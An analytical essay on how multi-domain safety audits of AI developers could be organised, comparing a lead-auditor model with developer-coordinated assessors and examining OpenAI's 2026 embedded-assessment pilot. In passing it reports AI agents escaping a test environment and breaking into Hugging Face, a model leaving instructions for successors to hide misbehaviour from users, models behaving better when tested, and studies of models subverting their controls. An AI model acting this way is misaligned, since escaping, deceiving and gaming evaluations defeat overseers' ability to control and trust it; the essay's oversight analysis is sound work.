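| Clearances and legal permission | No | Cyber auditors need the consent of system owners and sometimes a security clearance. Biology auditors may need ethics approval and have to follow export controls. Child-safety auditors need legal authorisation before they risk creating or keeping illegal material. |

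## One lead auditor answers for the whole

Someone has to combine these different kinds of results into one judgement about Calder. Brundage and colleagues propose giving this job to a lead auditor, which would either hire the specialists or head a group of them. The lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, including the parts it could not have done itself.

The best argument for this arrangement is that it gives the lead an incentive to look for gaps between the specialists' work, because any such gap is a fault in the lead's own audit. A specialist has no particular reason to look for them. The lead also assigns the work, so it can close the gaps it finds. Suppose the security team finds that forty Calder employees use an internal version of the model without filters. The lead can ask the biology team to test that version right away. If Calder had hired the teams separately,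 somebody would first have to persuade it to amend the biology contract, which Calder might not want to do.

The arrangement also fits the division of labour that Buck favours, because one organisation can weigh evidence that another produces.

### The lead auditor's duties

The lead starts by deciding what the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions about safety and how. Calder's specialists would mostly look at the models and systems. Nobody hired to test biology or child safety will ask what Calder's largest computer cluster was used for in March, or whether the manager who approves releases gets a bonus for launching on time. The answers could still overturn the specialists' findings, because the cluster may have been used to train a model that none of them has seen,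 and a manager who wants the bonus may waive the safeguards they tested. The lead has to investigate these things itself or hire someone who can.

The lead auditor also has to fit together evidence that arrives at different times. Suppose a governance review in March finds that Calder follows its release checklist, and the biology team clears a new model in June. In July, automated monitoring shows that a filter is off for some users. This undermines the biology team's conclusion, but the team has already moved on to another client. Brundage and colleagues assign the lead the task of connecting the two findings.

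They concede that no standard method exists for combining everything into one picture of a company's risk. They call for research on an "organizational safety and security case", a structured argument that would do this. Until someone develops one, the overall conclusion depends heavily on the lead auditor's judgement.

The lead's role grows with the level of assurance. One small team may be enough for an AAL-1 audit, but at AAL-3 the lead would stay for years and bring in many subcontractors. For AAL-4, the highest level, the proposal calls for several independently selected teams that share no dependencies, and possibly more than one lead.

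### Subcontracts, consortia and separate security tests

There are two main ways to assemble the team. In the first, Calder signs a contract with the lead, and the lead signs subcontracts with the specialists. "Flow-down" terms repeat the duties of the main contract in each subcontract, so the biology laboratory has the same duties as the lead to keep secrets and disclose conflicts of interest. The subcontracts also have to pass on rights, and the lead can't pass on access it never obtained. If the main contract lets "the auditor" use the unfiltered model but doesn't mention subcontractors, Calder's lawyers can deny the laboratory access. The lead should find out what its specialists need before it signs anything.

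In a consortium, several organisations take on the audit together. This lets small organisations compete for work that none of them could lead alone, and a research group may prefer it to working under an accounting firm. But a consortium keeps the main advantage of a lead auditor only if one member, or every member, answers for the whole. If each member answers only for its own part, Calder has bought four separate audits, even if they are presented as a single report.

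Security may fall outside both arrangements, because developers already buy security checks on their own. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that Anthropic was certified under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and that OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls. Brundage and colleagues accept that a developer may commission this work separately, provided the lead auditor sees the findings.

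The lead would need more than a certificate. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that standards of this type concern how an organisation manages risk, not how a system performs. Calder's lead needs to know whether the thief in the criterion could copy the weights, so it needs the penetration testers' full report, including any weaknesses that Calder has chosen to accept.

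### What finance requires before one auditor relies on another

A multinational company may have subsidiaries in thirty countries, and the firm that audits the group often relies on other auditors for some of them. The IAASB, the board that writes international standards for financial auditors, sets the rules for these group audits in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022). One partner at the group auditor remains ultimately responsible for the audit, even when "component auditors" at other firms do much of the work. The standard also sets out the group auditor's duties when it relies on them.

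| Stage | What the group auditor has to do | The equivalent in Calder's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Before accepting the job | Decide whether it can expect enough evidence, and get management to agree to provide information and access to people | Turn the job down if Calder's own restrictions would make a conclusion impossible |
| Before relying on another auditor | Confirm that the other auditor will cooperate, is independent, and has the skill and time | Ask whether anyone at the biology laboratory owns Calder shares, and whether four days is long enough |
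| During the work | Supervise most closely where the risks are high or judgement matters most, and pass on relevant information promptly | Tell the biology team as soon as the security team finds a way to reach the weights |
| When findings arrive | Judge whether the work is adequate, decide whether to read the underlying files, and arrange more work if necessary | Read the biology team's test records as well as its summary |
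| When reporting | Give one opinion, and tell the board about any concerns over a component auditor's work | Tell Calder's board if the child-safety team's scoring was unreliable and how the lead dealt with it |

If a component auditor breaks the independence rules and nobody resolves the breach satisfactorily, the group auditor cannot use the component auditor's work. Under the same rule, a lead auditor that learned in the final week that the laboratory's director owned Calder shares might have to get its biology evidence elsewhere.

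In financial audits, the group auditor's report doesn't name component auditors unless the law requires it. That convention would suit AI audits badly, because Calder's readers would want to know who tested the biology and could learn little about that from the lead's name. The lead could instead name its specialists and state, as a group auditor who names component auditors must, that this does not reduce its own responsibility.

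The standard is less useful to a consortium. Joint auditors in a group audit count collectively as the responsible partner, but the standard does not cover the relationship between them. A consortium auditing Calder would have to settle in its own contract what happens if, for example, two members disagree about the conclusion.

The record of group audits is also less reassuring than the rules. When the IAASB (2022) published the revised standard, its chair said that regulators had identified group audits as an area requiring attention. An online guide by Ciferi reports that French inspectors found deficiencies in how auditors handled component work in 57% of 145 group audits in their 2023 programme. That figure is second-hand and concerns a French standard, and a deficiency of this kind doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, if the figure is roughly right, experienced firms in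 a mature profession often fail to supervise one another properly. The revised standard applies only to financial periods that began on or after 15 December 2023, so those inspections provide little evidence about whether it works.

### When one field's finding undoes another's

Calder's biology claim shows why the lead auditor can't just compile the specialists' reports. Suppose the unfiltered model gives serious help with biological weapons, and Calder relies on filters that run on its own servers. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without those filters, so the biology conclusion depends on what the security team finds about the risk of theft.

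Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the next year there is a 2% chance that someone gets serious help by defeating the filters and a 10% chance that someone steals the weights. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%. Improving the filters enough to halve the first risk reduces the total only to 10.9%, while halving the risk of theft reduces it to 6.9%. A biology auditor who recommended better filters could be right about the biology, but Calder would do better to spend its next million dollars on preventing theft.

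Once the lead has noticed the dependency, it can assess how much the dependency matters. If the model gives little help with biology even without filters, theft weakens this claim much less. The effect also depends on who could steal the weights. If Calder can keep out a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service, the biology conclusion holds against the gang, unless the intelligence service passes the weights on or loses them. The lead can state in the validity conditions that the biology conclusion assumes the weights stay under Calder's control, which the security audit found likely against criminals and unproven against states.

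Other dependencies are less obvious. Brundage and colleagues note that a model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but still enable harm over a long chain of steps with other software. The cyber team may have studied such chains while the biology team tested only single chats. The teams' recommendations can also conflict. The child-safety team might want Calder to delete minors' conversations quickly, but the biology safeguard relies on stored conversations to catch people who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

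A lead could find many of these problems fairly easily by asking each specialist team to list what its conclusion assumes about other fields, then checking whether anyone had tested those assumptions. For example, the biology team would list "nobody has stolen the weights", and the lead would check whether the security report supports that.

### How small chances of error add up

Suppose the lead adds unintended behaviour, about which Calder made no claim, so that the audit covers five domains. Suppose also that each domain has a 5% chance of containing a material failing that the specialist misses, for example because one domain in four has a material failing and specialists catch 80% of them. An executive who reads five reports of this quality might assume that the whole audit also has about a 5% chance of missing something.

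The true figure is much higher. If the misses are independent, the chance that no specialist misses anything is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.226

The audit therefore has about a 22.6% chance of missing at least one material failing. With ten domains, the chance would be about 40%. These figures exclude mistakes by the lead, which might receive five accurate reports and overlook that theft undoes the biology safeguard. A 5% chance of such a mistake would raise the total from 22.6% to 26.5%.

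To keep the chance of at least one miss across the five domains at 5%, each specialist's chance of a miss, *p*, has to satisfy (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.95, which gives *p* ≈ 1.0%. If one domain in four has a material failing, specialists would have to catch about 96% of these failings instead of 80%.

More testing can reduce the risk of missing a flaw when a miss would be due only to chance. A safeguard that fails in 1% of conversations would get through 299 independent test conversations without a failure about 5% of the time, and through 457 about 1% of the time. The lead would therefore pay for about 50% more tests to cut the risk from 5% to 1%. But extra tests won't help if the team is testing the wrong version of the model or asking the wrong kind of question.

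Financial auditors call a similar problem aggregation risk. Errors too small to matter in one subsidiary can add up to one that matters for the group, and the risk generally grows with the number of parts that auditors examine separately. The group auditor therefore has to set a lower error threshold for each part than for the whole. This is easier with money, because five missed overstatements of €3 million add up to €15 million, while a missed hacking ability and a missed grooming failure can't be added together. Calder's lead can still decide how large a chance of a miss to accept in each domain.

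It can also borrow the rule that component auditors report every error that would not be trivial for the group. The security team might dismiss a shared password as minor, and the biology team might dismiss a gap in the logs. Together, these two problems could let somebody use the unfiltered model without leaving a record.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the five specialists has a 5% chance of raising one, there is a 22.6% chance that at least one will. Specialists who report problems on weaker evidence so that they miss fewer will raise more false alarms, and a lead auditor who can't tell these from real ones may start to ignore both.

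All of this assumes that the specialists' errors are independent, which is doubtful. Calder might give all five teams a version with stricter filters than the one it will release, or the model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a shared problem that makes all five teams miss a failing at once, and that each team's own errors bring its total chance of a miss to 5%, as before. The chance of at least one miss falls to about 12.6%, but the chance that all five miss together rises from about one in 3.2 million to 3%. When that happens, no specialist disagrees, and the five clean reports seem to confirm one another.

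If five specialists each have a 5% chance of a miss, the chance that at least one of them misses something is between 5%, if they always miss together, and 25%, if no two ever do. Limiting each specialist to 1% would keep the overall chance at or below 5%, however their errors are related. But a shared problem with a 3% chance puts every specialist over that limit, no matter how many tests they run. The lead has to remove the problem at its source, for example by checking for itself that the test version matches the release. It also has to avoid adding a blind spot of its own. If the lead tells every team to assume the same unskilled attacker, all five may miss what a skilled one could do.

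### Who answers for a mistake

Naming a lead auditor doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept blame. After a disaster, the lead could argue that it relied on the biology laboratory, which could respond that the lead gave it only four days to do its work.

Finance deals with this by making one partner responsible, whatever the others did. PwC, one of the largest accounting networks, objected that a draft of the revised standard placed "excessive sole responsibility" on that partner and diminished the responsibility of component auditors. PwC has an interest here because its own partners carry this responsibility, but the objection has some merit and applies even more strongly to Calder. If the lead cannot follow the biology in detail, it may be unable to prevent the mistakes it is responsible for, and a laboratory that has no responsibility has less reason to be careful.

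Signatures could help with both problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. They cite research on a British rule that requires the responsible partner to sign financial audits, and report that the rule improved results. The specialists could sign their own findings too. This would put the laboratory's reputation at stake, and the lead would still answer for deciding to rely on the laboratory.

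A lead auditor's signature is worth less if the auditor could never pay the damages for a serious mistake. Auditors usually have far less money than the developers they audit, and Brundage and colleagues worry that fear of lawsuits will make them refuse the riskiest systems, which need auditing most. A lead would be especially exposed to lawsuits because it answers for every domain. The proposed remedy is limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. Broader protection could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

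Some lead auditors may be responsible in name only. Suppose a former Calder engineer who still owns Calder shares starts a testing company. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the developer from leading the audit. They would let other shareholders take part if they disclose their shares, because many people who understand these systems own shares in the companies that build them. Recent employees could also work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. The engineer could evade the rule by finding another firm to sign the report while the testing company does all the real work.

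Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this loophole but see it as no decisive reason to abandon the rules on conflicts of interest, because a lead can act as a front whatever those rules are. They see it as a further reason to require signatures. That is a partial answer at best, since a firm willing to act as a front may also be willing to sign. Financial auditing is stricter. Its independence rules also cover component auditors, and the partner has to be involved enough in their work to judge whether the main conclusions are right. Extending the independence rules in this way might exclude too many experts from Calder's audit, but requiring the lead's involvement would not. The lead could also publish how it divided the work and the fee, so that readers could judge whether it was acting as a front, for example if 90% of both went to one subcontractor.

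### Whether the lead can judge its specialists

The comparison with finance is weakest here. A group auditor and a component auditor are both accountants. The group auditor can judge the component auditor's competence by considering whether they share methods, training and professional oversight, and by reading published inspection reports. Calder's lead auditor would have few of these aids when hiring a biology laboratory.

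A lead without biological training can still confirm that the laboratory tested the right version, followed the plan it registered and reported every result. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, such a lead could have noticed if the researchers had reported only the more favourable analysis they designed afterwards, but it could not have judged whether the five laboratory tasks were a good model of building a virus.

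Experience with online platforms suggests that this limitation matters. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large platforms, including the algorithms that recommend content. According to Brown, the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but the field was not ready to assess how the algorithms behaved, largely because suitable criteria did not exist. Brown has a stake in the debate because he works for BABL AI, an audit firm that pushed for the standard behind these audits and also certifies auditors. Still, he criticizes both kinds of firm, saying that technical firms often lack training in assurance and assurance firms often lack technical depth.

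For a thorough review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four accounting firm with domain experts. For a less ambitious review, they suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm. Several of them also worked on the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so the two papers don't support the idea independently. Pairing doesn't settle which partner should lead. An accounting firm may supervise the process well but accept a weak biology test, while an evaluation firm may spot the weak test but keep poor records and miss problems in Calder's governance.

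Brundage and colleagues propose that every auditor have, at minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with outside specialists for narrower subjects such as biological weapons. A lead that met this standard would be well placed to judge most of its team, but few organisations are likely to meet it soon. Accreditation could help the lead choose specialists. The lead could also pay a second laboratory to repeat part of the biology work, and the proposal would require auditors to document their methods well enough for another auditor to repeat the work. Agreement between the laboratories would be weaker evidence if both used the same flawed test version or made the same assumptions about attackers.

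### Too few organisations to choose from

Leading an audit of this size takes lawyers, secure offices, project managers and enough money to survive a dispute with the client. Large professional firms already have these, so a rule that every audit needs a lead could leave a few of them with most of the market. Brown quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which wants a field that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". If one firm led the audits of five developers with the same methods, a blind spot in those methods would affect all five. Developers may also worry that an auditor shared with a competitor will leak their secrets.

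Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to monitor auditing capacity and, if too few organisations dominate, to step in with training programmes or support for new firms. They also suggest recruiting academic researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Consortia would help smaller organisations compete.

These measures could produce plenty of lead auditors and still leave a shortage of specialists. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and every lead will want to hire them. Calder and its competitors might each choose a different lead, but all the leads might send the biology work to the same laboratory.

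## The developer chooses and coordinates the assessors

Calder could also coordinate the work itself, without a lead auditor. It would choose an assessor for each question, sign a separate agreement with each one, and decide what they may see. Large developers already do this. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company coordinated outside tests of GPT-5 for several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, the planning of laboratory work, and scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In November 2026, OpenAI invited four organisations to send embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months.

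### What speaks for the developer

The developer already knows things that an outsider would need weeks to learn. Calder's engineers know which versions of the model exist, which logs cover which servers, and whom to ask about a filter that behaves oddly. They have also built a good "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* explains that results depend partly on the harness. Calder could lend its harness to a cyber auditor, who would otherwise have to build one.

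Calder also has the strongest interest in protecting its secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors receive only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it. A lead auditor who shared Calder's secrets with five subcontractors would create five more places from which they could be stolen.

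Speed is the most practical argument. Two willing parties can sign a contract tomorrow, whereas a public overseer usually needs a law, a budget and staff. OpenAI named its assessors about two months after it promised them. A willing developer can also give outsiders access to a model during training. Until recently, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, companies brought in outside reviewers only shortly before a public launch, too late to catch bad behaviour as it first emerged in training.

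The Forum describes three jobs for these outsiders. In confirmation, they check the developer's work. The biology assessor might rerun Calder's tests, or ask whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. In robustness assessment, they bring their own methods, such as trying to get past Calder's filters with tricks the company hasn't thought of. In supplementation, they provide expertise the developer lacks, as when a virologist helps Calder design a test. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, but that a model near one might also need robustness assessment.

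These jobs involve very different degrees of independence, and a developer that coordinates its own assessors can blur the difference. The virologist works for Calder, however good the test is. The Forum concedes that confirmation has a weakness too, because reviewers who only read documents learn how the safeguards are supposed to work but may never find out how they work in practice.

The Forum doesn't offer much of a plan for coordination either. It leaves broader AI auditing out of its report and says the field still has to create, among other things, ways for developers, assessors and policymakers to work together.

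The main objection to this arrangement is that the developer can steer assessors away from trouble. How much this matters depends on what the developer knows. Suppose that Calder makes ten safety claims, that two of them are false, and that it can afford to have four tested. There are 210 ways to choose four claims from ten, and 70 of them avoid both false ones. An outsider who chose at random would therefore pick at least one false claim two times out of three:

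1 − 70/210 ≈ 0.67

If Calder knows which two claims are false and avoids them, the chance is zero. If it has no idea, its choice is no worse than a random one, and may be better if its engineers have a hunch about where the problems are. Coordination by the developer is therefore a reasonable way to find problems that nobody suspects, but it is poorly suited to exposing those that someone at the company would prefer to keep quiet.

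### From the Hugging Face attack to the pledges

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

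METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. The researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The researchers still found several vulnerabilities, so controlling the access doesn't guarantee a developer a favourable result.

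TecnoAndroid reports that many safety researchers, including some at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, believe that outsiders stationed permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can verify that, but Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the industry in his newsletter thezvi, judges everything OpenAI has done since against that pledge.

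Ten days later, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains two definitions on which the document depends. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and it has to state its assumptions and whatever risk remains. OpenAI named four priority areas:

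- The safety cases themselves, including whether staff kept to their conditions and whether training rewards deception.
- Safeguards, including whether they survive attempts to bypass them and whether they stop the model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- Dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.
- Critical incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

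OpenAI expected several assessors to divide this work by expertise. That is a plan for a multi-domain audit, at least on paper, although the list of dangerous abilities does not include child safety.

The document also contains seven principles for how the work should run. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarizes them. Assessments should be clearly defined and agreed by both sides, with transparent methods and competent, independent assessors. Access should be proportionate, within the limits set by law, security and intellectual property, and publication should protect confidential information. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and could request redactions. Most of this is sensible, but "proportionate" leaves open who decides how much access is appropriate, and in practice OpenAI has decided. Altman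 also told the United Nations Security Council that industry and governments should create a safety standard together, so he may not see rules written by one company as a permanent solution.

At the end of September, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which committed them to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. ITPro reported that OpenAI describes its commitment under the Accord as independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessor who spent a week reading selected documents could arguably satisfy that commitment, but not Altman's earlier promise.

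Anthropic made the first pledge, but OpenAI seems to have been the first to act on one, as TecnoAndroid noted in November. OpenAI therefore has the most detailed terms for embedded assessment.

### The four assessors

OpenAI announced its pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. All four assignments concern either alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, or the safeguards that should catch it when it doesn't.

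| Assessor | What it examines | People and time, where published | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and correct unwanted behaviour | – | Lessons and findings as the work goes on; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
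| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) so far; perhaps later a broader test of monitoring | – | – |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks from early December | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's assignment has the clearest structure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its subject as "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it under control. OpenAI claims that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. There is some reason for concern. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI had found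 that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, left instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. To test the claims, Apollo gets relevant code and training data and the results of training runs, and can query checkpoints. The assignment comes fairly close to an audit of one domain, because Apollo starts with stated claims and ends by judging them.

METR may set its own priorities, but only within the one training run it agreed on with OpenAI. It will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The second assessment, which covers monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

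Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has a different role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug and improve training. Mowshowitz remarks in thezvi that this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but in the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is mostly supplementation, and counting it as a fourth independent check would be misleading.

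Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examines the tests themselves. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They also get selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents from safety cases, and they can run some of their own tests. The two organisations plan to follow this with a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

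### The terms of the pilot

Each assignment begins with an agreed scope. Transluce may ask for more access later, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security, or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad.

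That last promise is hard to enforce. A log that shows a failed safeguard may also reveal how the safeguard works, so OpenAI could have both a good and a bad reason to withhold the same file, and Apollo couldn't tell which one led to the decision. Publishing refused requests helps, because a long list of refusals would look suspicious, but an assessor can't request files it doesn't know about.

Transluce's team works on site, with devices and a workspace provided by OpenAI. OpenAI has to approve each member in advance, checking for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but they also let OpenAI reject a critic. If Transluce suspected that this had happened, it could presumably say so publicly.

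OpenAI also controls most of Apollo's conversations with its staff. It selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee outside that group approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio). This rule would probably deter the employees who most need to talk in private.

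What Apollo learns in conversation is also subject to a procedure called attestation. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in March, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. Otherwise, Apollo may say only that it asked for an attestation, that OpenAI refused, and how this limits its conclusions. The procedure protects readers from employees' errors, such as a misremembered date, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's accurate statement out of the report if Apollo cannot verify it.

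The pilot's conflict-of-interest rules include disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can take a job where their old loyalties or confidential knowledge would matter. CNA reported that AI companies worry evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one source of pressure. However, OpenAI covers the computing costs, and Transluce still depends on OpenAI's goodwill for the follow-up assessment.

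Disputes go first to Transluce's contact person at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the committee. The committee is independent of the company's management, but every step stays within OpenAI's institutions. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest a procedure such as arbitration.

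Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report before publication and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights. This is an improvement on the summer exercise, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own.

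The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. If Transluce gets its worst results on a model that OpenAI's staff use every day but the public has never seen, it could not publish any of them, though the Safety and Security Committee would receive them in full. The pilot is supposed to improve understanding of internal use, but internal use is the area the public will learn least about from Transluce's work.

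### What the first phase leaves out

None of the four assessors examines whether OpenAI's models help people with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether children can use them safely, or whether thieves could steal the weights. If Calder copied the pilot, it would get four reports that mostly cover unintended behaviour and don't address any of its four claims.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it never meant the pilot to cover everything. It says some questions need long work on site, while assessors can answer others by testing models at or near release, as SecureBio did with Astra. It also calls the pilot the first phase. Because the pilot is limited, it is important to know which outside tests exist and which domains they miss, and only OpenAI can compile a complete list.

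Even within alignment, the pilot covers only part of what OpenAI prioritised in September. It includes no independent investigation of a past incident, although METR had asked to analyse incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. This omission is awkward because, as ITPro reported, California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Brundage and colleagues would consider that check a basic part of any audit.

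Nobody in the pilot draws a conclusion about OpenAI's safety as a whole, so the pilot may not meet the Accord's requirement that signatories hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026.

### The argument over employee-like access

Critics mostly agree that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised, and the assessors don't claim otherwise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they tell assessors what they have missed.

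OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

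Both sides could be right about the facts. Few outsiders have ever seen a checkpoint from OpenAI's largest training run, and METR may learn more from one than from a year of Slack messages. OpenAI also has good reasons to keep outsiders out of its Slack, which presumably contains personnel matters and secrets unrelated to safety. But the terms suit an assessor who already knows what to look for. Much of the appeal of employee-like access was that someone who reads widely and talks to whoever is around can come across a problem that nobody put in the scope.

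In thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, as calling METR's assignment extremely narrow. Calvin still considers the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards broader ones, and his position seems about right.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers doubted whether Apollo could reach a definitive finding. These may be the same limits that Apollo had announced in November. Either way, a finding of "no evidence of subversion" would cover only the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to include.

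### The October dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately while working with an outside group on safety. They have since accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise, which Korbak called an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI has responded as it did to its other critics, by saying that standards don't exist yet and that access will grow.

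Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. Altman had already made a public commitment, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Nobody had a good answer. Balesni has an obvious grievance, but his account fits the terms the assessors published a few weeks later.

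Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the dismissals were justified. An employee who gives an evaluator confidential information may be breaking a legitimate rule or doing what an embedded assessment requires, depending on what the employer had authorised. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so has a position in this debate.

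His worry would stand even if OpenAI had dismissed all three employees fairly. Their remaining colleagues, some of whom will now be talking to Apollo, still know that the three lost their jobs over what they told outsiders. A careful engineer might answer only the questions asked. If Calder wants its assessors to learn much from its staff, it should tell employees in writing what they may share, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

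### Who sees the gaps between the four

The four assignments overlap, so it is useful to share evidence. Apollo will judge, among other claims, the claim that strong tests do not bring out subversion. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests work well. If Transluce finds in January that these tests rarely catch deception, clean results from them should reassure Apollo much less. If METR finds a model hiding its mistakes in the large training run, Apollo would want to know before it decides whether training encourages subversion.

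There is no public sign of an arrangement for passing such findings on. The assessors have separate agreements and different timetables, and they will publish separately after separate redactions. Transluce could warn Apollo informally only if its duty of confidentiality allowed it.

OpenAI is therefore the only party sure to see all the findings. Like a lead auditor, it could notice that Transluce's finding weakens Apollo's and ask Apollo to look again, and its safety staff might well want to. But if nobody did this, a lead auditor would be responsible for the gap, whereas OpenAI might benefit from it, at least until something went wrong. The Safety and Security Committee is better placed to ask difficult questions, since it will get Transluce's unredacted findings, but it would need all four assessors' full findings and someone with the technical knowledge to compare them.

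In a different arrangement earlier in 2026, the evaluator coordinated the work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR reviewed several developers, each of which shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report on all of them, so it could compare practices that no single company could see side by side. METR still needed the developers' approval to disclose their non-public information.

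OpenAI could close much of the gap in its pilot while keeping that control. It could let the four assessors read one another's unredacted drafts under the confidentiality rules they have already accepted, and ask them to list together the important questions none of them examined. If Calder coordinated its own audit, it should write both steps into the contracts from the start.

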